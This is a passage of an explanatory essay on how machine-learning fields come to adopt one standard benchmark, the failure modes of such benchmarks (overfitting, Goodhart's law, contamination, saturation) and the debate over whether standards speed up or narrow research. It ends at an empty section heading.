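# What happens to a research field when one evaluation suite becomes standard

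## What a shared benchmark is and how one becomes the standard

In machine learning, a *benchmark* is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule on which researchers compare systems. Fields tend to settle on one, and almost every paper then has to report results on it. Image recognition settled on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Machine translation settled on BLEU, a 2002 metric that scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with human reference translations. Toxicity research settled on Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment reads. Two younger fields, AI safety evaluation and LLM unlearning (attempts to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained language model), seem to be doing the same. Researchers disagree about whether settling on one benchmark is good for a field.

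Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for much early AI work. Researchers had promised the agency translation and object recognition within months or years, and fell far short. DARPA responded in the late 1980s by adopting what is now called the Common Task Framework, which set concrete problems, provided public training data, and scored entries on data the competitors had not seen. Researchers now justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score, a practice Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase, call the field's "iron rule".

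### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a city council wants software that summarizes a resident's letter in one sentence. A university group collects 1,000 letters, and for each one a clerk writes down the five words that any decent summary would have to contain (for instance "streetlight", "Elm", "broken", "March" and "repair"). The letters and the clerk's lists are the *dataset*, which the group names Letterbox. The group publishes 800 letters for teams to build programs with and keeps the other 200 as the *held-out test set*, which no program may learn from.

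The *metric* is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Here it is the share of the clerk's words that turn up in the program's sentence, averaged over the test letters:

$$\hat{S}(f)=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} m\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a letter, $f(x_i)$ the program's summary of it, $y_i$ the clerk's five words and $m$ the share of them found. A program that finds 620 of the 1,000 words scores 62 per cent. A public table that ranks programs by this number is a *leaderboard*.

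The score on those 200 letters matters mainly as an estimate of how the program would do on an endless supply of similar ones. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the program is independent of the test letters, the letters are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

The group could also run a *shared task*, an organised competition. Every team receives the same 200 new letters on a Monday and returns its summaries by Friday, and the organisers score them all in the same way. Unlike with a standing leaderboard, teams can't submit a slightly better version for the same letters the following week.

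If the group then adds tests of sending letters to the right department and spotting urgent ones, and packages all the tests in one toolkit whose results teams report together, it has an *evaluation suite*. Suites usually come with an average score, which depends a good deal on which tests are included. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, used the results of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, to rank the models again on every possible choice of four tasks. Across the 70 choices, six different models ranked first.

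### How one becomes the standard

Most benchmarks never become the standard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, cites a survey of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority were widely adopted.

A benchmark is more likely to become the standard if it is easy to run and takes little compute. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny, pixelated images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Researchers could try an idea on CIFAR-10 and scale it up to ImageNet only if it looked promising. ImageNet also became easier to use over time as people wrote more software for it.

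Some direct evidence on this point comes from AI safety. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 31 benchmarks for language-model safety, and two doctoral researchers tried to run the code. Only 39 per cent of the benchmarks had code that ran as published. Their papers were cited at a significantly higher rate than papers with no accessible code, but papers whose code needed repairs were not. How well the code was written made no detectable difference to citation rates.

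Researchers can test on any dataset, but reviewers push them toward the standard ones. Dehghani and colleagues write that every author in the field eventually gets the complaint that a paper lacks results on dataset X. The safe response is to run X next time, whether or not it suits the method. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one reported results on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE.

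Each paper also makes the next comparison easier. The first team to use Letterbox must run every rival program itself, while the tenth can copy nine rows of results from earlier papers, along with the settings and often the code. A better benchmark that appears at that point has no earlier results to copy, so a benchmark that took the lead by accident can keep it. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers often introduce a benchmark together with a new model, and that if the model becomes popular the benchmark does too, even when nobody meant it as a standard.

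Well-known backers also matter, though the evidence is mixed. DARPA had the money and authority to impose its framework. In Chu and colleagues' data, the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author correlated strongly with its citation rate (0.71, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking), but a company's involvement made no significant difference. These correlations come from only 31 papers, and citations are an imperfect measure of use. Prominent researchers may also build better benchmarks, although their code was no better. Governments can give benchmarks an official role, as the EU's AI Act does in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. In the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the standards institute NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on draft guidance for running benchmarks. The draft covers common methods and does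 not endorse a particular test.

Nothing in this list involves checking that the benchmark measures the right thing. Wide use is therefore weak evidence of quality, since a bad benchmark with working code and a famous author could become the standard in the same way as a good one.

### Three ways a standard can fail

Letterbox can go wrong in three ways. In each story below, the council starts with the same 62-point program, whose summaries a panel of readers rates 3.0 out of 5.

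*Test-set overfitting* means that scores rise because people chose their methods by results on the same test items, and the gains do not hold on new items of the same kind. Suppose a team trains 100 equally good variants of the program that differ only in their random starting values. With just 200 letters, chance gives each variant's score a standard deviation of about two points. If chance affects each variant independently, the best one will score roughly two and a half standard deviations above their true level of 62, and the team reports 67. On 200 new letters the winner drops back to 62, even though nobody cheated and the metric and the letters are sound.

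*Metric overfitting* means that scores rise on the metric to which a team tuned its system, while the quality the metric is meant to measure does not rise as much. Another team notices that the clerk's words are mostly nouns and place names, and builds a program that packs as many of them as it can into its one-sentence summary. The program scores 80 on both the test set and fresh letters, so it has not overfitted to the test set. The readers find the summaries fuller but clumsier, and still rate them 3.0. The keyword score and the readers had ranked programs in the same order until a team tuned its program to the score directly.

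*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. For studies of cognition, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a construct as the abstract ability or form of knowledge that the researcher wants to study. Suppose the group advertised Letterbox as a test of understanding residents' complaints, but took all 1,000 letters from a web form whose first box reads "State your request in one sentence". A program that copies the first sentence scores 80 on both old and new form letters, and the readers rate its summaries as good, at 4.0. Then the council runs it on its ordinary post, where people get to the point in the third paragraph, and the rating falls to 1.5. The scores accurately measured performance on form letters, but the benchmark was mislabeled from the first day, before anyone had tuned a program to it.

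| Program | Score, test letters | Score, fresh letters of the same kind | Readers' rating, fresh letters | Readers' rating, the council's real post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 62 | 62 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Luckiest of 100 variants | 67 | 62 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Keyword packer | 80 | 80 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First-sentence copier (web-form letters) | 80 | 80 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Eriksson and colleagues recount a real case of the copier, an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, because most of the positive images showed patients already being treated.

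Metric overfitting and poor construct validity are harder to separate than they appear in the table. ImageNet's competition counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a program's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while five plausible guesses for a dog in a street can earn nothing. They treat such a metric as another threat to validity, and the flaw does exist from the start. It becomes metric overfitting only when teams begin to exploit it. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different fixes. Letterbox could deal with the keyword packer by changing the metric and keeping the same letters, but it would need new letters to deal with the first-sentence copier.

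### Contamination, saturation and meta-evaluation

*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. If someone posts the 200 test letters online with the clerk's lists, a language model trained on web text may be able to recite the answers. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. Eriksson and colleagues report that GPT-4 regularly solved the ones added before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones.

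*DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, counts both exact copies of test items and training text that is close in meaning but worded differently. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on such reworded duplicates raised scores even on items of the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. So testing on fresh Letterbox letters, which would expose test-set overfitting, could fail to detect this effect. A different test of summarising would be more likely to reveal it.

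*Saturation* is the state in which top systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the scores of the leading models (five, by default) must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. Five Letterbox programs scoring between 96 and 97 would qualify if two clerks agree on only 97 per cent of the key words. Five programs with indistinguishable scores around 70 would not, and the paper calls that stagnation. The best methods now correctly read about 99.87 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic image benchmark, so it does little to show which method is better. Researchers often still rank systems by saturated benchmarks, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the weak evidence behind many claims to a record score.

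*Meta-evaluation* means testing a metric itself, against human judgement or against models whose true state is known. The Letterbox group could ask readers to rank ten programs and see whether the keyword score gives the same order. It could also take a working program, make it drop every place name, and check that the score falls. Neither result stays valid indefinitely. The metric would have passed the first check if the group had run it before the keyword packer came along.

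### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Metric overfitting is the one of the three failures that Goodhart's law describes. The keyword score was a decent guide to summary quality until teams optimised for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation, and distinguishes four ways it can happen. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Selection can also reach extreme regions where the old relationship no longer holds. The person in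 charge can break the causal link between proxy and goal by intervening, or someone with different aims can break it. The keyword-packing team is closest to the last case, since it wanted a high rank and the council wanted good summaries.

The team with 100 variants more or less selected for noise. Read broadly, Goodhart's law therefore also covers test-set overfitting, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explicitly says that overfitting can count as an instance. The law does not explain the web-form letters, because that benchmark was a poor measure of understanding before anyone targeted it.

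How much damage the law predicts depends on the errors. Write the score as $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the quality one wants and $\varepsilon$ an independent error with mean zero. If both follow bell curves, then

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality and the $\sigma$s are the standard deviations. Take 4 points for quality and 2 for error, and the fraction is 16/20. A program that scores 10 points above average is then, on expectation, 8 points better than average. The leaderboard flatters the winner, but choosing by score still works. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* contrasts this mild case with one in which very large errors are rare but a good deal more common than equally large differences in quality. There the relationship can turn negative among the top scores, so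 that the higher of two leading programs tends to be the worse one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and quality are independent, and find that where large values of both are very rare this does not change the nature of the effect.

This suggests that one big loophole matters more in a benchmark than many small inaccuracies. The keyword trick added 18 points without improving quality, and once a few teams know it, they take the top places in the ranking.

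### The positions in dispute

Some people argue that a common standard drives progress because it lets a whole field see which methods work and build on them. Critics argue that it narrows and misdirects research because researchers stop pursuing work that doesn't improve benchmark scores. Others think a standard is worth having only if the field tests the benchmark and sets rules for its use.

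## The case for a single shared benchmark

Much of the case for a shared benchmark comes from people who worked on speech recognition and machine translation. Both fields lost most of their American funding in the 1960s and won it back twenty years later, partly by agreeing to regular tests that outsiders scored.

### How speech research lost its funding and got it back

*Fred Jelinek* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, traces the collapse to John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired, known as ALPAC, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a less well-known part of its report, the committee called for more basic research on language instead. Pierce did even more damage in 1969 with a letter to an acoustics journal about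 speech recognition. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything definite.

Pierce concluded that engineers should stop and wait for the science. Jelinek's group at IBM, which began work on speech in 1972, instead compared algorithms on the same training and test material, using an automatic score fixed in advance. Liberman calls this method "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof", echoing Pierce's charge that researchers sold the field through glamour and deceit.

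In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and applied the same idea to whole research groups, which now had to compete with each other. The computational linguist Kenneth Church argues in *Emerging trends* (2017), a tribute to Wayne, that no other sort of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America. According to Liberman, DARPA's first motive was to reassure sceptics. People noticed later that the programme also sped up research.

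### How outside scoring worked

A laboratory in 1980 that wanted to show its speech recogniser worked might record its own engineers reading from a small vocabulary, decide what counted as an error, adjust the program until it did well on those recordings, and report the best run. Even if reported honestly, the result would be useless to outsiders, because a rival laboratory with a higher score might just have picked clearer speakers.

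Wayne's programme took these choices away one at a time, starting with the recordings. Wayne enlisted the standards institute NIST to create and look after shared speech data. One of the first results was a dataset called TIMIT, which Hardt and Recht (2021) describe in their machine-learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each. The division into training and test material was fixed, and groups using the dataset couldn't pick their own speakers.

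The programme also fixed the scoring rule before the competition began. The usual rule for speech is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words the speaker said, $S$ the number the program got wrong, $D$ the number it left out and $I$ the number it added. One TIMIT sentence is "Bright sunshine shimmers on the ocean". A program that returns "Bright sunshine simmers on ocean" has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, so its error rate is 33 per cent. A laboratory that made up its own rule could decide that small missing words don't matter, and report 17.

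NIST then ran each evaluation as a shared task, on recordings that no group had heard. Groups saw their scores only after submitting their answers, so they couldn't try twenty settings and report the one that happened to score best. They also couldn't hide a bad result, because the sponsor and the other groups saw everyone's scores.

The researchers lost control over what counted as success, and many disliked it. Liberman recalls that some complained the constant tests made them feel back in kindergarten. But they came to accept the tests. Church, in a passage that Hardt and Recht quote, remembers people who had objected to two tests a year and later tested themselves every hour.

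### Why a shared test might speed a field up

That hourly testing is probably the most important part of the argument about speed. A researcher with a fixed test and an automatic score can try a small change in the morning and know by lunch whether to keep it. Liberman thinks speech recognition and translation became usable through a very large number of these small improvements, without any major breakthrough. The tests also made it easier for newcomers to start, because the task and the data were already there. And they gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress to defend its budget during the decades before there was a product to sell.

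A shared score can also settle arguments. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to the rest. A paper with an evaluation section was unusual in the early 1990s, and a decade later a paper without one was. In Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, the two veterans add that shared benchmarks helped neural networks, which many researchers had dismissed when there was no good way to check whether they worked. (ImageNet is the best-known example.)

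The statistician David Donoho gave the argument its most general form. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he called DARPA's Common Task Framework, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he argued that fields speed up sharply once researchers share their data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on a common challenge. He called the result "frictionless reproducibility". Any researcher can download last month's best method, confirm its score, change one part and publish the improved version. If the data or code is missing, they have to spend weeks rebuilding the earlier work first.

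Hardt and Recht recount that around 1960, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs tried Woody Bledsoe's character recognition method on 1,800 handwritten letters and digits they had scanned from 50 people. They reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe found their numbers suspiciously low and asked for the data, so Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe used 40 of the writers for training and 10 for testing, and got about 60 per cent of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, used the same split and got 41.7 per cent wrong. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7 per cent, and found that people misread 15.7 per cent. Sharing the data had turned a dispute about whether a method worked into a series of error rates that anyone with the data could try to beat. But Highleyman may have sent out fewer than twenty copies, and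 the data was largely forgotten.

Hardt and Recht describe machine learning as mostly trial and error. In their view, researchers may build a model however they like, even by guesswork, provided that the final test is sound. They acknowledge that this approach relies heavily on the test. Software engineers have made a similar argument. *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* (Hasselbring, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Walter Tichy, who thought that benchmarks "help weed out poor techniques quickly" and that many researchers could share the work of building one.

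The most impressive success of a shared benchmark is in biology. Since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 round, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so much better than every other entry that biologists accepted the result almost at once. They would have been much harder to convince if the company had reported the same accuracy on proteins it chose itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that AlphaFold 2's developers John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024.

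None of this shows how much of the progress came from the shared tests. A summary of Liberman and Wayne's later history of DARPA's language research, written by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, credits strong multiyear funding, growing datasets and faster computers alongside the common task method. No comparable country or field had these other advantages without the tests. Church and Liberman also mention less encouraging evidence from two surveys by the speech researcher Roger Moore. Speech experts thought in 1997 that various goals were about a decade away, and in 2003 they still thought the goals were about a decade away.

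### Information retrieval: gains that did not add up

Better evidence comes from fields where researchers published improvements for years without an enforced common standard for comparing them, and someone later checked those improvements.

Trouble seemed unlikely in information retrieval, the study of search. The field had used shared tests since the 1960s, and Church and Hestness remember its researchers taking numbers more seriously than personalities. Since 1992 NIST had run a yearly competition, TREC, which produced collections of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents were relevant. These collections were open to anyone afterwards, and hundreds of papers used them.

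In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat and colleagues gathered the results on TREC collections published at two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones. But the baseline, the older system each new method had to beat, was usually weak, and often scored below the median system from the original competition. Only a handful of the new methods beat the best automatic system from the year the collection first appeared.

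Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best system in the original competition scored 0.33 and the median system scored 0.26. Over the next decade, ten teams each start from a simple system at 0.22 and raise it to 0.25. All ten gains are real, and each paper can report a significant result. Yet no team has reached the old median, and combining the ten ideas might not help much, since several may fix the same weakness.

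The same team checked for progress in a second way in *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009). Scores from different years are hard to compare because some collections are harder than others. So the team ran five publicly available search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, and compared the original entries' scores with theirs. Neither the median entry nor the best ones had improved overall, which is remarkable because the field had been publishing significant gains the whole time. The study covers only one kind of search and only entries to TREC, so we can infer little from it about commercial search engines.

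Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of past results so that researchers could compare their work with the best, but the habit of choosing weak baselines continued. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Wei Yang, Jimmy Lin and colleagues (2019) looked at papers that used a popular TREC collection from 2004. They found no upward trend in scores, and the best score was ten years old. They then added five recent neural methods to a strong baseline, and only one improved it significantly.

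Search did improve soon afterwards. In January 2019 Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho applied the language model BERT to MS MARCO, a large Microsoft dataset with a public leaderboard, and beat the previous best score by 27 per cent in relative terms. The leaderboard already showed everyone's best result, so readers could see that the baseline wasn't weak. But MS MARCO also supplied far more training data than the TREC collections, so the advance itself can't be credited to the leaderboard.

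### Metric learning: old methods under equal conditions

Metric learning (unrelated to evaluation metrics) trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together, so that it can match, for example, two photographs of a bird species that was not in its training data. Researchers compete mainly by inventing loss functions, the formulas that measure the network's error during training. By 2020, papers were claiming to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from the 2000s.

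Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim tested those claims in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). They found that many papers had compared a new loss function on a newer, stronger network with an old loss function on an older one. Some had also changed the size of the network's output or how the images were cropped. Many papers also had no separate validation data and reported the highest test score reached during training, which leads directly to overfitting the test set.

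So they retrained the same network with more than a dozen loss functions, keeping the image processing and output size the same, on three standard datasets of birds, cars and online products. They tuned each loss function's settings automatically for 50 rounds, using only the training classes. They then trained the network ten times with each loss function's best settings and reported the average result with its uncertainty.

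Most of the progress disappeared. On the bird photographs, the contrastive loss from 2006 found a correct match about 68 per cent of the time, and none of the newer methods clearly beat it. On cars and products, the best newer methods were ahead by a few points. Musgrave and colleagues called the real improvement over the years "marginal at best". Their results show that readers couldn't tell from the published comparisons whether a gain came from a better loss function or a better network. They don't prove that every new idea was worthless, because the setup may have disadvantaged methods that need a particular network or a larger batch of images.

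### A standard attack on image classifiers

An image classifier can be right about a photograph and wrong about a copy that looks identical to a person, because someone has changed the pixels very slightly in just the right way. From about 2014 researchers published many defences against such *adversarial examples*. The figure they reported was robust accuracy, the share of test images on which the classifier stays right whatever small change an attacker makes:

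$$A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The limit $\varepsilon$ is commonly 8 steps on a scale of 255. The bracket is 1 if the classifier $f$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if $f$ is right under every permitted change.

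Researchers can't try every possible change to an image, so they run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the images for which it finds none. The attack may miss some harmful changes, so the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A weaker attack makes a defence look better, and the people who built the defence usually chose and tuned the attack themselves.

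*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from recent papers. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. One defence fell from about 71 per cent to about 1 per cent. The drop came from the change of attack, since the models were the same ones the papers had described.

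Later in 2020 Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack and lets anyone download the models. The best robust accuracy on the small images of CIFAR-10 rose from about 60 per cent in early 2020 to about 74 per cent in 2024. This progress is slower than the earlier papers had suggested, but much more of it is real. A fixed attack has limits too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one. RobustBench therefore leaves out some types of defence that AutoAttack handles badly, such as those that add randomness, and corrects an entry when someone finds a stronger attack.

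Much of the attention has moved from image classifiers to language models, though the problem remains unsolved even for CIFAR-10. With language models, it's harder to define a "small change" or a wrong answer, and researchers are again grading their own defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

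### Does this require a single benchmark?

For the most part, these cases support only a common procedure, which is a weaker requirement than a single dataset or metric. Researchers in all three fields already shared their data, and the inflated claims came from something each author could still choose.

| Field | What researchers already shared | What each author still chose |
|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | TREC collections, relevance judgments, metrics | The baseline |
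| Metric learning | Three photo datasets, the main metric | The network, the training settings, when to stop |
| Adversarial robustness | CIFAR-10, the size of the permitted change | The attack |

The repairs didn't reduce the field to one test either. Musgrave and colleagues kept all three datasets, and AutoAttack combines four attacks. Even DARPA used a succession of tasks and fresh test recordings. Computer hardware is another example. In the late 1980s manufacturers advertised whichever speed figures suited them, so buyers couldn't compare machines. Church and Hestness describe how a consortium called SPEC, founded in 1988, got manufacturers to run the same broad collection of programs, from compilers to physics simulations. Each manufacturer reported one average of its speed-ups over a reference machine, but a buyer who cared only about compilers could still look up the compiler result.

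Supporters of a single benchmark reply that if a field has ten acceptable datasets and lets authors pick three, authors can pick the ones that favor their method. The winner on SuperGLUE changed with the choice of tasks, which suggests that picking datasets can make a large difference. But a compulsory suite prevents this as well as a single dataset does, because authors can't choose in either case.

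The better argument for a single benchmark is that it takes less computation. Musgrave and colleagues needed roughly 8,000 training runs to tune more than a dozen loss functions on three datasets, with 50 rounds each and four runs per round. Few groups can do that for every paper. A single test that needs little computation lets a student with one computer take part, and it gives the field one record of past scores, which makes weak baselines easier to spot.

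Enforcement may be harder to arrange than either. Wayne could make outside scoring a condition of funding, but Armstrong and colleagues could only offer a database and hope that reviewers would insist on its use.

The people who argued for evaluation have also become less comfortable with the results. Church and Hestness say the field is better off than it was, but fear that "mindless metrics" could replace the old empty debates. The speech researcher Jack Godfrey noticed that systems did much better in academic competitions than on the real tasks sponsors were paying for, a difference they call Godfrey's Gap.

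## The case that a single benchmark narrows a field

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, tell much the same history but draw a less favorable conclusion. They agree that DARPA's tests rescued AI research and sped it up. But the tests also left the field with one measure of merit, accuracy on unseen data. Koch and Peterson think this is a large part of why most researchers ended up working on ever-larger neural networks. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single productive crop.

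### How rival methods faded

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, from researchers trained in the 1970s and 1980s to DARPA programme managers and technology executives. They also searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches, then estimated how fast new papers on each approach appeared.

Before 2012, several families of methods were popular in turn. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning a person can inspect, gave way in the mid-1990s to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin and come with mathematical guarantees. In 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while the number on everything else stayed roughly level. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), the count may understate the change because the 14 venues it covers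 don't include ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded that year.

Koch and Peterson write that deep learning's rivals "effectively faded away", which is strong wording given that the number of papers on them stayed flat. They reason that the whole field was growing exponentially, so a flat count meant a shrinking share. If 200 papers a year deal with support vector machines while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 8,000, their share falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but as much work on them appears as before. The count therefore shows that the growth went to deep learning, but not that researchers abandoned the older methods in large numbers.

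### Why benchmarks might be to blame

Koch and Peterson base their causal claim mostly on interviews. If reviewers judge a paper by whether it sets a record, a young researcher's safest plan is to make a small change to the model that holds the current one. After 2012 that model was usually a deep network, and the reliable way to improve a deep network was to add data and computing power. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that this was "the path of least resistance", since some gain was guaranteed and an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. Google and Facebook had the data and the computers, and little commercial reason to fund riskier ideas.

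Other standards of merit became less important at the same time. Machine learning papers used to print learning curves, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it learned from, but Koch and Peterson say that benchmark tables have largely replaced them. Suppose one program reaches 90 per cent accuracy after 1,000 examples and another reaches 95 per cent after a million. A learning curve shows that the first program needed far fewer examples, while a benchmark table lists only the two accuracies.

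Benchmarks alone can't have produced this monoculture. By 2012 researchers had been competing on them for 25 years, and several families of methods had flourished throughout. Koch and Peterson's explanation is that reviewers still cared about theory, and that with little data and slow computers the families scored about equally well. The monoculture required a method whose accuracy kept improving with more spending. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which makes a similar argument, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded what large networks did best, and the networks were so opaque that reviewers had little besides the score to judge them by.

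### A few datasets from a few institutions

There are better numbers on how concentrated the benchmarks themselves are. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers in 133 tasks, such as face recognition and machine translation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

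$$G_s=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers in the task used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per dataset. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median coefficient across tasks was 0.60. A task whose five datasets were used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times would have that coefficient. After adjusting for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though by less in language processing.

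However, the coefficient can rise even when the leading dataset loses share. Adding five new datasets to the example, each used once, raises the coefficient to 0.76 but lowers the leader's share from 55 per cent to 52. Some of the observed increase could therefore come from a growing number of datasets that hardly anyone adopted. Koch and colleagues found that researchers working on most tasks create many datasets for those tasks but use them less than datasets borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.5 per cent of the papers on image generation reported tests on a dataset made for that purpose.

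Koch and colleagues' most quoted result is that twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. (A paper that tests on three datasets counts as three uses.) Some of this concentration is harmless, because large datasets are expensive and a benchmark is only useful for comparison if many people run it. The researchers suspect that the institutions also shape what the field works on, but say they can't test this with their data.

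Concentration on datasets is also different from concentration on methods. Researchers can test a hundred unrelated methods on the same set of photographs. The datasets narrow the methods only if the choice of dataset affects which method performs best.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a single benchmark often narrows a field. They compare the process to a lottery, because a new method is judged good only if it suits the tasks the community happened to pick.

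Suppose two programs compete on the three tasks of the Letterbox suite, and the organisers are considering a fourth task in which programs must recognise when two letters complain about the same thing. The scores are invented.

| Task | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 70 | 66 |
| Choosing the department | 84 | 80 |
| Spotting urgent letters | 78 | 75 |
| **Average of three tasks** | **77.3** | **73.7** |
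| Matching duplicate complaints | 50 | 67 |
| **Average of four tasks** | **70.5** | **72.0** |

Program A wins comfortably on three tasks and loses on four. If $d_k$ is A's lead on task $k$, adding a task to a suite of $K$ tasks reverses the order whenever

$$d_{K+1} < -(d_1+d_2+\dots+d_K)$$

A's leads add up to 11 points, but B is 17 points ahead on duplicates, so B takes first place even though neither program has changed. A is still the better choice for a council that never needs to match duplicates. The example also shows a bias that Dehghani and colleagues find in averaging, where one bad result can give a low rank to a program that is excellent at everything else.

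The later effects matter more for the narrowing argument. Suppose the organisers leave out the fourth task, and thirty groups build on program A, improving its settings and writing fast software for it. Three years later A is much better than B, perhaps even at matching duplicates, and the field seems to have chosen well. Dehghani and colleagues accept that building on a winner is a valid way to make progress. But they ask how much a different class of models would have improved with the same effort, which the later scores can't show.

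The SuperGLUE data supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Nearly 60 of the 70 possible four-task suites disagreed about the order of the top three or top five models. But many of the 55 models were variants of one design, the Transformer, so the changes in order could come from fairly small differences between similar models. The data doesn't show that a different suite would have sent research toward a different family of methods.

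In fields with no settled suite, such as recommender systems, researchers commonly pick tests that favor their own methods, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery". But when a suite is compulsory, the whole field's results depend on one selection of tests.

### Why a bigger suite doesn't solve the problem

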